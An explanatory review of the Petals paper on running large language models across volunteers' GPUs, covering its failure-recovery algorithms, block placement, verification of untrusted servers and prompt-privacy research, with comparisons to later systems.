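# The Petals NeurIPS 2023 paper on fault-tolerant language model inference over the internet

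## Running 100-billion-parameter models on modest hardware before 2023

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, presented in the main track of NeurIPS 2023, describes Petals, a system for running language models too large for any one participant's graphics card (GPU). Each participant loads part of the model onto a card they already own, and the parts work together over ordinary internet connections. The paper is by Alexander Borzunov and seven co-authors, including Max Ryabinin, Tim Dettmers and Colin Raffel. Most of the eight were then at Yandex, HSE University, Hugging Face or an American university. Offloading, the usual method for people with a single card, keeps the model in ordinary memory and copies it to the card piece by piece. Borzunov and colleagues claim that Petals generates text up to ten times faster than offloading with Llama 2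 (70 billion parameters) and BLOOM (176 billion).

*PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) described a working version of the system and already contained much of the 2023 design. The later paper drew more notice outside the field. In *Import AI 354*, a newsletter on AI and policy, Clark (2023) took it as a sign that it would become harder to control how large models are adapted.

### How a large model produces text

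Nearly all of a language model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, are in its transformer blocks. These layers all have the same structure, and text passes through them one after another. Each block has an attention step, which lets each position in the text use information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network. It also has normalization and a connection that adds the block's input to its output.

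BLOOM, which the BigScience research collaboration released in July 2022, has 70 blocks. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the model has 176.2 billion parameters and passes each token (a word or a piece of one) from block to block as a vector of 14,336 numbers. About 3.6 billion of the parameters are in the embeddings, the table that turns input tokens into vectors and is also used to score candidates for the next token. Each block has a little under 2.5 billion.

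A language model can process all the tokens of a known text in one pass, but it must generate new text one token at a time, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. This process is called autoregressive generation, and each new token requires a full pass through every block of the model. Borzunov and colleagues count the communication rounds needed when a model's *n* layers sit on different machines. Training on a sequence of *t* tokens takes on the order of *n* rounds, while generating the same sequence takes on the order of *n* × *t*. They therefore found generation harder to do efficiently than fine-tuning, although fine-tuning might be expected to be the heavier job.

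Attention adds a second burden because at every step each block uses the keys and values it computed for all earlier tokens. Most systems store these in an attention cache on the GPU. OPT-175B, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, has 96 blocks and vectors of 12,288 numbers. For a model of this size, the cache for one 2,048-token sequence holds 2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2,048 numbers, which take up about 9.6 GB at two bytes each. Recomputing everything at each step avoids the cache, but the total work then grows with the cube of the sequence length. Borzunov and colleagues observe that for short sequences, recomputing is often still quicker than fetching a cache from ordinary memory or disk.

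### The memory arithmetic

BLOOM's parameters take up 352 GB at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. A GeForce RTX 3070, a consumer gaming card of the time, has 8 GB of memory, so it would take 44 of them to hold the model. Memory was the main obstacle. Borzunov and colleagues estimate that one such card has enough computing power to run a complete BLOOM inference step in under a second if the parameters could fit.

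The figure of 44 is a lower bound. It comes from dividing the model's size by the memory of one card, but a Petals server holds whole blocks. One BLOOM block takes about 4.9 GB at 16 bits, so an 8 GB card has room for only one, and the true count is nearer 70.

Quantization, storing numbers in fewer bits, was the obvious way to reduce memory use. The simplest 8-bit method finds the largest value in a table, scales everything so that it becomes 127, and rounds the rest to whole numbers. A single huge value makes this too imprecise, because the others are then rounded to a few whole numbers near zero. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that models from about 6.7 billion parameters upwards have such outliers in every layer, up to twenty times the size of other values but confined to a handful of the vector's dimensions. The models depend heavily on these outliers, and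 setting them to zero worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1,000 percent.

Their remedy was to split each matrix multiplication in two. Dimensions with a value above 6, about 0.1% of the total, stay at 16 bits. The rest run at 8 bits, with a separate scale for each row and column, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own row or column. This shrinks BLOOM by a factor of 1.96, to roughly 180 GB, and cuts the number of 8 GB cards needed from 44 to 22. If each card must hold whole blocks, the number is about 24, with hardly any space left for attention caches.

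Going from 16 to 8 bits causes almost no loss of quality. Averaged over three standard tests, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and WinoGrande, BLOOM's score rose from 70.1 to 70.3 and OPT-175B's fell from 75.3 to 74.9. BLOOM's small gain is presumably noise. The tests require only short answers, so they are only indirect evidence about long generated texts, but the results show no sign of a problem.

The 8-bit model is also only a little slower, though Borzunov and colleagues slightly understate the difference. They put the overhead at about 5% for a single sequence and call it negligible for larger batches, but their figures for the same eight GPUs also show a loss of about 5% at a batch size of 32 (100.6 tokens per second against 95.8). Dettmers and colleagues make a better case for the 8-bit model. They ran it on three A100s, Nvidia's data-centre card, instead of eight, and at a batch size of 32 it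 was slightly faster than the 16-bit original.

### What a user could do in 2022

Someone who wanted to use BLOOM in the summer of its release had three options. The first was to own or rent the hardware. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the model needed eight A100s with 80 GB each or sixteen with 40 GB (InfoQ, 2022). BigScience put the rental cost at under $40 an hour, according to The Next Web. *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists a node of eight A100s at $10 an hour with a three-month commitment, or about $22,000 in total if billed around the clock.

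By the same analysis, the node was cheap for heavy use. It could produce 150 million English words a day for $240, where OpenAI's hosted GPT-3 would have charged $4,000. That is about 1,700 words a second, which a node reaches only by generating many texts in parallel. A single conversation on eight A100s ran at about four tokens per second, or some 360,000 tokens a day, for the same $240. The post's author also estimated that 5,000 people had the skill to set up BLOOM, with a 90% interval from 100 to 45,000, but had not tried it and later acknowledged that it might be easier than the estimate implied.

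By autumn 2022, 8-bit weights had considerably reduced the hardware needed to run models of this size. Dettmers and colleagues list a server with eight RTX 3090 cards, 192 GB of memory in all, as enough for BLOOM. A well-equipped university lab might have such a server, but a student with one or two cards still had too little GPU memory to hold the model.

The second option was a hosted API, where the user sends text to a company's servers and gets text back. Hugging Face (2022), in *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*, offered one on the day of the model's release to anybody without "8 A100s to play with". Few alternatives were better for plain text generation. However, researchers could not usually inspect the model's internal states or change how it ran, and the price per token was prohibitive for some projects. Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023) adds that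 a provider can withdraw a model, after which nobody can repeat the experiments done on it.

Offloading, the third option, gave full control on one cheap GPU, provided the computer had about 300 GB of RAM or disk space, but it was slow. The GPU loads one or a few layers, runs them, discards them and loads the next ones, until the whole model has crossed the link between memory and GPU. This is tolerable for a large batch of texts, because each layer does a lot of work every time it is loaded. When a person is waiting for a reply, though, the model generates one token at a time, and each token requires the whole transfer again. For BLOOM, that took at least 5.5 seconds per token on the best hardware of 2022.

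### The price of a token over a network

Splitting the model across several GPUs avoids the copying because every parameter stays in GPU memory. The two common methods are tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism. In tensor parallelism, each device computes a slice of every layer, and all devices exchange results before the next layer can start. In pipeline parallelism, each device holds one or more whole layers and passes on only the output of its last one. Clusters commonly use tensor parallelism within a machine, where the links are very fast, and pipeline parallelism between machines. BigScience combined both to train BLOOM on 384 A100s.

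Only pipeline parallelism looks practical over the internet, because tensor parallelism would need an exchange among all devices in each of BLOOM's 70 blocks for every token. A pipeline splits the model into stages, each a run of consecutive blocks on one machine, and needs only one exchange per stage. The messages are also small as long as each machine keeps the attention cache for its own blocks, because then only the newest token's vector has to travel. For BLOOM, that vector is 14,336 numbers at two bytes each, or 28 KiB, which Petals compresses to 14 KiB. A 100 Mbit/s connection carries 14 KiB in just over a millisecond. Even with 22 stages, all the messages for one token total about 300 KiB, compared with the 176 GB that offloading moves per token at 8 bits.

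If each stage requires a 100-millisecond network round trip, 22 stages add 2.2 seconds per token before any computing, and 44 stages add 4.4 seconds. Both methods therefore delay every token, but the delay from offloading depends on the size of the model, while the delay from distribution depends on how many machines are in the chain and how far apart they are. Quantization helps both about equally, since halving the bytes halves both the copying and the number of stages. Larger cards or nearer machines can reduce the delay of distribution further, and Petals takes advantage of this.

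### The first Petals paper

Borzunov and colleagues posted the first Petals paper on 2 September 2022, less than two months after BLOOM came out, and gave an oral presentation of it at a NeurIPS workshop that year. They revised it in March 2023 and published it that July among the system demonstrations of ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics.

A computer in Petals can be a server, a client, or both. A server holds consecutive blocks of the model on its GPU. A client holds the embeddings, picks a chain of servers that together cover all the blocks, and sends its vectors through that chain. All the servers for one model form a swarm. For BLOOM, a client needed 12 GB of RAM and no GPU, and a server could run on an 8 GB GPU.

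Fine-tuning divides the work between clients and servers in the same way. Retraining all of BLOOM in the usual way would take almost 3 TB of GPU memory, so the servers keep their blocks frozen and only pass gradients back. Each client trains and stores its own small set of extra parameters, so several clients can train for different tasks on one swarm without interfering with each other.

The authors measured speed in steps per second, meaning tokens generated per second for one sequence. In the 2022 text, BLOOM ran at 1.22 steps per second on three servers with an A100 each and a fast local network, and at 0.97 on twelve smaller virtual servers. On fourteen real machines in homes and university labs across Europe and North America, it ran at 0.68. That is a slow reading pace at best, but it is usable for conversation, and none of those machines could hold the model alone.

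The 2023 paper does not cite this earlier one, so the only way to see what is new is to compare the two texts. Much of the mechanism was already in the 2022 paper. Clients stored the inputs they had sent to each server, and when a server disconnected, they sent those inputs to a replacement to rebuild the lost attention cache. Servers announced their blocks in a shared directory. A new server took the contiguous run containing most of the weakest blocks, and all servers periodically checked whether redistributing the blocks would help. The 2023 paper repeats the passage on this redistribution almost word for word.

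The later paper mostly adds precision and evidence. It gives pseudocode for the recovery procedure, describes its overhead, and tests it against simpler methods at several failure rates. It also gives an explicit formula for choosing blocks and tests it on a simulated swarm of 206 servers. The routing algorithm is new, and servers can now pass results directly to one another. The experiments include Llama 2, 4-bit weights and a measured offloading baseline, whereas the 2022 paper only calculated one. Borzunov and colleagues describe theirs as the first algorithm, to their knowledge, that can run models of over 50 billion parameters on unreliable, distributed devices. That claim seems fair for the two papers together but too strong for the 2023 paper alone.

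The 2022 abstract described pooling the resources of parties "trusted to process client's data". The 2023 abstract instead describes volunteers and devices that may disconnect abruptly. Both papers, however, include a warning that whoever serves the first blocks may be able to reconstruct the client's text.

The 2023 paper addresses two questions about running models on volunteers' machines. One is how to keep inference and fine-tuning reliable when any machine can drop out without notice. Each reply depends on every server in the chain, so if each of 22 servers has a 1% chance of leaving during a reply, about one reply in five will lose a server and the attention cache for that server's blocks. Professional clusters have failures too. BigScience lost one or two GPUs a week while training BLOOM, but it had spare machines ready in the same building, which a volunteer swarm does not.

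The other question is how to divide a model among machines that have uneven hardware and can join or leave at any time. A swarm has no central coordinator, so each server must choose which blocks to hold, and together the servers must hold every block. If no server holds block 31 of BLOOM, the swarm can't generate any text, even if many servers hold the other 69 blocks.

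## The 2023 method for continuing generation when a server fails

When a server drops out in the middle of a reply, its blocks are easy to replace because they are the same for every user and, in a healthy swarm, other servers hold copies. Its attention cache is harder to replace because it is specific to one text, and the only copy was in that server's memory. Without the cache, no other server can process the next token correctly.

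### Why restarting and resending fail

Restarting generation from the beginning after a server fails is practical only for short texts and short chains. Generating 1,024 tokens on a chain of four stages takes 4,096 transfers. If each transfer has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of completing a run without a failure is 0.999^4096, or about 1.7%. With 22 stages, it is about one in six billion.

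The other simple remedy is to keep no attention cache. The client sends every past token to every stage at each step, so after a failure it repeats only the current step. But at step 500 it sends each stage 500 vectors instead of one, and total traffic for *n* stages and *t* tokens grows as O(*n*·*t*²). For 2,000 tokens generated with BLOOM, each stage would receive about 57 GB, which takes over an hour on a 100 Mbit/s connection. With a cache, each stage receives 57 MB in total.

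### Two caches and three algorithms

Borzunov and colleagues keep the attention cache on the server and add a client-side cache of every vector the client has sent to each pipeline stage. If the server fails, any other server with the same blocks can recompute the lost keys and values from these vectors, because the blocks' parameters do not change during generation. The client-side cache is also much smaller than the attention cache. It stores one vector per token for a whole stage, while the attention cache stores two per token for every block. For a server with seven BLOOM blocks, that is one vector per token instead of fourteen.

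Algorithm 1 runs on the client. The client picks a chain of servers by a shortest-path search, opens a connection to each one and creates an empty record of each server's inputs. It then turns the prompt into vectors and sends them to the first server. When the output comes back, the client adds the input to that server's record and sends the output to the next server. It uses the last server's output to choose a token, then starts the next round with only that token's vector.

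Algorithm 2 runs on the server, which first creates an empty attention cache for each of its blocks. Whenever vectors arrive, the server runs them through its blocks in order, adds the new keys and values to the caches and sends back the result. It stops when the client closes the connection.

The client runs Algorithm 3 when a server fails to respond. Suppose the failed server held blocks 31 to 37. The client bans it and looks for the fastest chain of one or more other servers that covers those seven blocks. If one server has blocks 31 to 34 and another has 35 to 37, the client sends the first server the inputs it stored for block 31. That server processes them all in one parallel pass, which fills its attention cache. The client stores that server's outputs, which are the inputs to block 35, and sends them to the second server. If a replacement also fails, the client bans it and searches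 again for servers to cover the remaining blocks.

Generation then resumes where it stopped. The client sends the first replacement server the newest token's vector, for which the failed server returned no output. Servers elsewhere in the chain keep their caches and repeat no work. Servers need no special recovery code, because a replayed history arrives in the same form as a long prompt. For beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, the client also sends each server a list of indices for reordering its attention caches after every step.

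Without failures, the method sends O(*n*·*t*) data, the same as ordinary generation with a cache. Each server failure adds O(*t*) data and requires recomputing that server's blocks. If every server failed after every step, the client would replay everything each time, and the method would be equivalent to generation without a cache.

For BLOOM, the record of one stage after 2,000 tokens is 2,000 × 14,336 × 2 bytes, or about 57 MB. Sending it at 100 Mbit/s takes 4.6 seconds, or half that with the 8-bit compression that Petals applies to activations, the vectors that pass between blocks. The user also waits for the client to detect the failure and for the replacement server to process the record. For a chain of 22 stages, the records take up about 1.3 GB of the client's memory at 16 bits per value.

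### The test with simulated failures

Borzunov and colleagues tested the method on a smaller BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters and 30 blocks. They split it into four stages of seven or eight blocks, each on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, an older gaming card. The four cards were in one computer, in isolated containers with no bandwidth limit. The team simulated failures by resetting stages at a set rate and ran each experiment 50 times. The speeds below are in steps per second, and the failure rate is the chance that any one transfer to the next stage fails.

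| Tokens | Failure rate | Cache, restart on failure | No cache | Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 17.1 | 3.44 | 11.4 |
| 128 | 0.0001 | 16.7 | 3.44 | 11.4 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 12 | 3.44 | 10.6 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 3.44 | 3.38 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1,024 | 0.0001 | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | not finished in an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

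The method is clearly better for long texts with frequent failures. At 1,024 tokens and a failure rate of 0.001, it ran at 7.76 steps per second, against 0.48 for restarting and 0.89 without a cache. (The restart speeds fit five transfers per token better than four, in which case only about 0.6% of runs would be unbroken.)

In the other six of the eight conditions, one of the simple remedies was faster than Algorithm 1. Restarting was fastest whenever failures were absent or rare. At 128 tokens with no failures, for example, it scored 17.1 against 11.4 for Algorithm 1, which the authors attribute to their less mature code. At 128 tokens and a failure rate of 0.01, working without a cache was slightly faster, at 3.44 against 3.38. Still, Algorithm 1 was never more than a third slower than the best method, while each of the others was very slow in at least one condition.

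The benefit of this method depends on how often volunteers leave. At one step per second, a server stays for about 17 minutes on average if the failure rate is 0.001, and nearly three hours if it is 0.0001. Borzunov and colleagues call the higher rates common on the internet and on cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim, but they give no data on how long real servers stayed. They also tested the full system for correctness, but not speed, by shutting down random servers during generation and fine-tuning, and found that the outputs and gradients were still correct.

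The comparison also leaves out a stronger form of restarting. The client already has the text generated so far, so it could send that text through a new chain as one long prompt instead of generating it again token by token. *LUMEN* (2026), a paper on failures in data centres, uses this method as one of its two baselines. The method would probably have done well in the 2023 test. The speeds in the table imply that each recovery at 1,024 tokens took Algorithm 1 seven to nine seconds, while the version without a cache took only about 1.1 seconds, on average, to run the whole text so far through all four stages.

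On slow connections, the client-side cache recovers faster than this kind of restart because only the failed stage has to receive the history again. For 2,000 BLOOM tokens and 22 stages at 100 Mbit/s, sending the history takes 4.6 seconds instead of about 100, if the stages receive it one after another. The test could not show this difference because it had unlimited bandwidth and only four stages.

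Data centres have other options because their links are fast. The other baseline in *LUMEN* restores attention caches from copies on a neighbouring machine. *FailSafe* (2025) also backs up the caches in advance, and combined with a quicker way of reloading parameters, this makes recovery 183 times faster. Over home connections, copying the cache of a seven-block BLOOM server would take fourteen times as much traffic as copying its inputs. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) argues that losing the progress of single requests matters little in a data centre, where one failed GPU can disable a group of dozens for several minutes and the priority is to get the group working again. Saving a reply's progress makes more sense in Petals, because the user is waiting for that one reply and other servers already have the missing blocks loaded.

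### Does everything pass through the client?

As written, Algorithm 1 routes every result through the client. Borzunov and colleagues add that in practice a server can send its output to the client and the next server at the same time. The client still gets the vectors it needs for its record, and the two recipients can compare checksums afterwards to confirm they received the same data.

According to the release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, the Petals developers added direct sending between servers in version 2.0.0, in mid-2023. They had left it out until then because of how the recovery algorithm worked. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Petals as a system in which the client forwards everything. That was true of early versions and may fit the modified version that Sun and colleagues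 ran, but it does not fit the standard software since version 2.0.0.

If the client forwards everything, each server adds a full round trip between itself and the client for every token. With direct sending, the vector makes one trip to the first server, one between each pair of neighbouring servers in the chain and one back to the client. If the client and 22 servers are all 50 milliseconds apart, this reduces the network delay from 2.2 seconds per token to 1.15. Users far from the servers gain more. A client 75 milliseconds away from ten servers that are 5 milliseconds apart would wait about 0.2 seconds per token instead of 1.5. But each server has to upload its output twice, adding 14 KiB per server for each BLOOM token.

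### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does not need this recovery method, because servers keep nothing between requests and there is no attention cache to lose. As in the 2022 design, the client keeps the trainable parameters, such as a few extra vectors placed before the text, and the servers' blocks stay frozen. The client sends a whole batch through the chain at once, and servers treat the learned vectors like any other input. If a server fails, the client discards the unfinished pass and repeats it.

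Failures are also rarer per unit of work in training than in generation. A forward and backward pass through 22 stages takes about 44 transfers, so at a failure rate of 0.001 per transfer, roughly one pass in 23 needs repeating. A server failure loses no training progress, because training changes only parameters held on the client.

### Servers that return wrong results

Algorithm 3 starts only when a server stops responding. If a server returns wrong numbers instead, the client saves them as the correct inputs for the next stage, and a later recovery would replay the error. The checksums don't catch this because they verify only that two machines received the same data. Borzunov and colleagues' claim that users get the same correctness guarantees as when running the model locally therefore holds only if every server in the chain computes correctly.

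The paper acknowledges in an appendix that a server could return wrong outputs, either to influence other people's text or to collect a reward without doing the computation, if the network ever paid rewards. The proposed defense is a set of validators that regularly test servers with requests resembling ordinary ones and ban any server that answers wrongly. Clients could also run the same data through two separate chains of servers and compare the results, which doubles the computation. Version 2.1.0 of Petals, also from 2023, lets a client exclude servers by name, but the user has to know which ones to exclude.

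Comparing results is difficult because machines that run the same model correctly can still produce slightly different results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions changes the result, and that order varies with the type of GPU and how busy it is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times, produced 80 different texts even though it always picked the most likely token. Cryptographic proofs would show whether a machine ran the model correctly, but they are far too slow. According to figures collected in *DiFR*, proving 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days.

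Their own method fixes the random numbers used to choose tokens and compares a provider's output with that of a trusted copy of the model. Over 98% of tokens then match exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly reduced the model to 4 bits. Smaller changes are harder to detect when the provider and the checker use different GPUs, as they usually would in a volunteer swarm. Another version compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. A similar check would suit Petals, because the client already has the inputs and outputs of each stage and could send the inputs to another server to compare results.

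Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, designed a checking system for networks like Petals. Verifiers run the finished text through the model in one parallel pass, compare selected activations while allowing for rounding, and send samples to a blockchain that penalizes cheating. Checking jobs look the same as ordinary ones, as Borzunov and colleagues wanted. The system relies on a majority of all verifiers being honest.

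According to Wang and colleagues, checking takes about 1% as long as the original generation. That seems plausible when a server generates one text at a time, because a parallel pass is then far more efficient. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that parallel processing is often only three to five times faster in practice, so checking would take 20 to 33% as long as generation.

*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest match to the proposed validators. A committee sends anonymous test requests to servers and keeps a reputation score for each one. However, every server in PlanetServe runs a complete model, and the paper rules out splitting a request among several machines. In Petals, a wrong answer could come from any server in the chain, so a validator would have to test each stage separately.

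### Servers that can read the user's text

The 2023 paper warns about servers with the first blocks and advises people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private swarm, for example among several labs that share a dataset. Recovering from a failure exposes the data further, because each replacement server receives the whole history of the text.

Research from 2025 shows that the 2023 warning about early layers was too narrow, because later layers can also leak prompts. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) used Petals as their main example and reconstructed prompts with over 90% accuracy in two of three settings. In the hardest setting, with few queries and no sample data, accuracy was usually still above 50%. They found that early layers leak the most. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against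 Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split Llama-65B among four participants and recovered 88.4% of the tokens from the data the last one received, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens almost completely from the middle of an 8-billion-parameter model. The advice to use trusted servers throughout the chain, not only at its start, therefore still holds.

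Simple defences give little protection. Qu and colleagues added random noise to the activations and still recovered 79.5% of the tokens. Dong and colleagues tried four defences, including storing the values in fewer bits, and none fully prevented recovery, so the 8-bit compression in Petals is unlikely to hide much. Borzunov and colleagues suggested two stronger protections: secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute on data that none of them can read, and hardware that prevents its own owner from reading the data it processes. PlanetServe uses such hardware, but it requires recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs, which few volunteers have at home.

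Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, tested a more modest defence in which the user's machine runs the first four layers and passes the activations through a narrow bottleneck that discards some of the information. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, this reduced the recovery of sensitive words, such as medical terms, by 15 to 35% and added less than 9% to the response time. Four blocks of BLOOM take up about 10 GB at 8 bits, so the same defence would be a heavy load for a Petals client, which otherwise needs no GPU.

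## Dividing the model among changing GPUs: the 2023 rules and their successors

A client can replace a failed server only if another server holds the same blocks. In Petals, each server chooses its blocks independently, and these choices determine which blocks have spare copies. Borzunov and colleagues gave servers a rule for choosing blocks when they join and a test for deciding when to switch to different ones.

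### How a new server chooses its blocks

Before a server joins for the first time, it measures how many tokens per second its internet connection and GPU can handle. It tests the connection through a public web service, times the GPU on a few forward passes, and uses the lower figure as its throughput. The connection is the limit for a server with an A100, 53 BLOOM blocks and a 100 Mbit/s connection. Sun and colleagues estimate that the GPU can process over 700 tokens per second, while the connection carries a little over 400.

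Each server announces its blocks and throughput in a distributed hash table, a directory split across the participants' machines. A new server uses this directory to add up, for each block, the throughput *t* of all servers that hold the block or are loading it. Loading takes a few minutes, so counting servers that are still loading makes it less likely that several new servers fill the same gap.

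Every token has to pass through every block, so the throughput of the whole swarm is that of its weakest block. A newcomer with room for *K* blocks considers every run of *K* consecutive blocks, sorts the throughputs within each run from lowest to highest, and compares the sorted lists:

`start = argmin over i of sorted([t_i, t_(i+1), ..., t_(i+K-1)])`

The server compares the lists lexicographically, choosing the run with the lowest first number, breaking ties by the second number, and so on. If two lists are identical, it takes the run nearer the start of the model. The blocks must be consecutive because a gap would add a network trip for every token.

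Suppose a model has six blocks with throughputs of 10, 10, 4, 4, 7 and 7, and a server joins with a throughput of 5 and room for two blocks.

| Run of blocks | Sorted throughputs |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10, 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 4, 10 |
| 3 and 4 | 4, 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 4, 7 |
| 5 and 6 | 7, 7 |

The lowest list is 4, 4, so the server takes blocks 3 and 4 and raises the throughput of each to 9. The weakest blocks are now 5 and 6, and the swarm's throughput has risen from 4 to 7. If the server had taken blocks 4 and 5, block 3 would have kept the swarm's throughput at 4.

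The rule can still produce a poor arrangement, because each server chooses its blocks before later servers join. For example, a model might have two blocks and three servers that can hold one block each. Two servers with a throughput of 1 join first and take one block each. The blocks are then tied, and the third server, with a throughput of 2, takes block 1. The swarm's throughput is 1, but it would be 2 if the two slow servers shared one block and the fast server took the other.

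Borzunov and colleagues compared the rule with the best possible arrangement, which they found by trying every one. The rule usually reached 90 to 100% of the best throughput. Such a search is feasible only for small swarms, and they knew of no fast exact method. One probably doesn't exist, because even the two-block case contains the partition problem, which asks how to split a list of numbers into two groups with sums as equal as possible. That problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

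### When servers move

Servers also leave, so each remaining server periodically checks whether the rule would now place it on a different run of blocks. If so, it simulates how all the others would respond to its move. It moves only if the swarm's throughput would end up at least 20% higher, and the other servers then make their own changes. In the two-block example, the slow server on block 1 would move to block 2 because that doubles the throughput.

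The threshold limits how often servers move, because a server that changes blocks discards the attention caches for the old ones, and clients in the middle of a reply have to recover as they would after a failure. With lower thresholds, servers moved too often. But a swarm can stay up to a sixth below the throughput it could reach, because no server will move for a gain of 19%.

The threshold also keeps servers from moving back and forth forever. If no servers join or leave and the simulated gains are real, each round of moves raises throughput by at least 20%, so twelve rounds would multiply it almost ninefold. Borzunov and colleagues found no oscillation in simulated networks of thousands of servers.

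### How a client chooses a chain

The placement rule does not account for distance, so a server far from everyone else counts as much as a nearby one with the same throughput. Location matters only when the client chooses a chain of servers. The client pings each candidate server to measure network latency, then adds the computing time per block multiplied by the number of blocks. It then looks for the chain with the lowest total, a shortest-path problem.

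For example, a server 100 milliseconds away that needs 5 milliseconds per block would take 150 milliseconds to run ten blocks. Two servers that are each 40 milliseconds away and need 2 milliseconds per block could run five blocks each in a total of 100 milliseconds. The client would choose the pair, despite the extra stop.

Clients keep these paths up to date in the background with D* Lite, an algorithm developed for robots in unknown terrain. When a server leaves or the client bans it, D* Lite adjusts the existing solution instead of starting again. Petals also has a mode that favours throughput over latency. Hakim and Hasan (2025) proposed a compromise between the two in *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference*, but had no private swarm to test it on.

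The time estimate leaves out whether a server has enough free memory for another attention cache. If the server doesn't, the client must wait and retry, and Sun and colleagues report that the pauses between attempts can grow to a minute. In a busy swarm, this waiting turned out to matter more than the choice of path.

### The simulated swarm

Borzunov and colleagues tested placement on 206 virtual servers without GPUs, using a model of 70 blocks, as in BLOOM. They gave each server a random throughput of up to 100 tokens per second and room for one to ten blocks. The number of active servers followed a sine wave to imitate daily cycles, from 15–25 at the lowest points to 100–110 at the peaks, with a different group of servers at each peak. Servers had room for 5.5 blocks on average, so the swarm could hold about eight copies of each block at the peaks but fewer than two at the lowest points.

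They compared four strategies:

- **Random placement** had zero throughput most of the time because some block was missing. The ends of the model are especially vulnerable, since only a server that starts exactly at block 1 can hold it. Even with 105 servers, the chance that none does is about one in five.
- **Balancing new servers only** worked reasonably well while servers were joining. When servers left, throughput fell quickly because the remaining ones never moved.
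- **Full balancing**, with a check every minute, kept every block available throughout and mostly stayed within 10 to 15% of the upper bound.
- **The upper bound** came from rearranging all servers optimally every minute. No real swarm could do this, because the servers would be constantly loading new blocks.

The simulation is good evidence that servers need to be able to move to a different part of the model after they join. It is weaker evidence about real use, because the authors invented the schedule of when servers join and leave, and they measured the swarm's throughput rather than how long a user would wait for a reply.

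Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in the related-work survey of *WWW.Serve* that Petals "cannot adapt to dynamically changing resources", but they cite no test. The 2023 simulation contradicts this claim, since full balancing kept the model running while about four in five servers left and others later took their place. It would be fair to say, more narrowly, that if an owner starts using a server's GPU for something else, the swarm may not account for it, because the server saves its first throughput measurement for later runs.

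### Planning the whole swarm at once

In *HEXGEN*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2023) made almost the opposite complaint, that Petals is slow because it relies on constant adjustment. Their system plans the layout in advance, using each GPU's memory and speed and the latency and bandwidth between every pair. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate plans and keeps the better ones, divides the GPUs into groups that each run a full copy of the model. A second algorithm then arranges the stages within each group.

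Stages can differ in their number of layers and GPUs. On three unequal machines, HexGen divided the 80 layers of Llama 2 (70B) into stages of 48, 20 and 12 and used tensor parallelism inside each machine. This layout was 2 times faster than one simpler layout and 19 times faster than another.

Jiang and colleagues compared HexGen with Petals on 30 rented GPUs in Iceland, Norway and Nevada. HexGen handled up to ten times the request rate and met deadlines up to 3.5 times shorter, but planning is only one of the differences between the two systems. The way HexGen runs the model also matters. In a separate test of HexGen alone, allowing uneven stages raised the request rate it could handle by up to a factor of two.

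Rented GPUs also stay online, which removes the problem that Petals was built to handle. Jiang and colleagues did test one case in which four GPUs left. HexGen found a new plan in under 30 seconds and still clearly outperformed Petals. That time covers only the search, however, and GPUs assigned new layers also have to load them. A volunteer swarm might lose another server before the new plan was in place.

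Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARALLAX*, also criticize Petals for making greedy choices and lacking global scheduling. They report up to 3.6 times the throughput of earlier decentralized systems, but they tested Parallax only against HexGen, not Petals. The 3.6 figure comes from one setting with the model Qwen3-32B, in which Parallax completed 0.40 requests per second and HexGen 0.11. On average, Parallax's throughput was 1.58 times HexGen's.

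The test conditions were also much easier than those in a volunteer swarm. Tong and colleagues discuss volunteer nodes, but they tested on seven GPUs in data centres with an average latency of 10 milliseconds.

Parallax is closer to Petals in design than the criticism suggests. A new GPU takes a run of layers starting at the weakest one, and GPUs publish their speeds in a distributed hash table. Parallax mainly adds a global plan, which it recalculates when a layer is missing or the load becomes too uneven. The plan keeps each copy of the model within one region and uses as few stages as possible to limit network delays. GPUs also update their published latencies every second or two, which steers new requests away from busy machines.

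Parallax calculated a plan for 256 GPUs in less than 9 milliseconds, so computing power is hardly the obstacle to global scheduling. In an open swarm, it is harder to get accurate information from volunteers' machines and to keep those machines in the swarm long enough to carry out the plan.

### Leaving room for attention caches

Sun and colleagues (December 2025) point out that a Petals server normally loads as many blocks as it can, which can leave too little memory for attention caches. They estimate that an A100 with 53 BLOOM blocks has enough computing power and bandwidth for over 80 short requests at once but enough memory for only 21.

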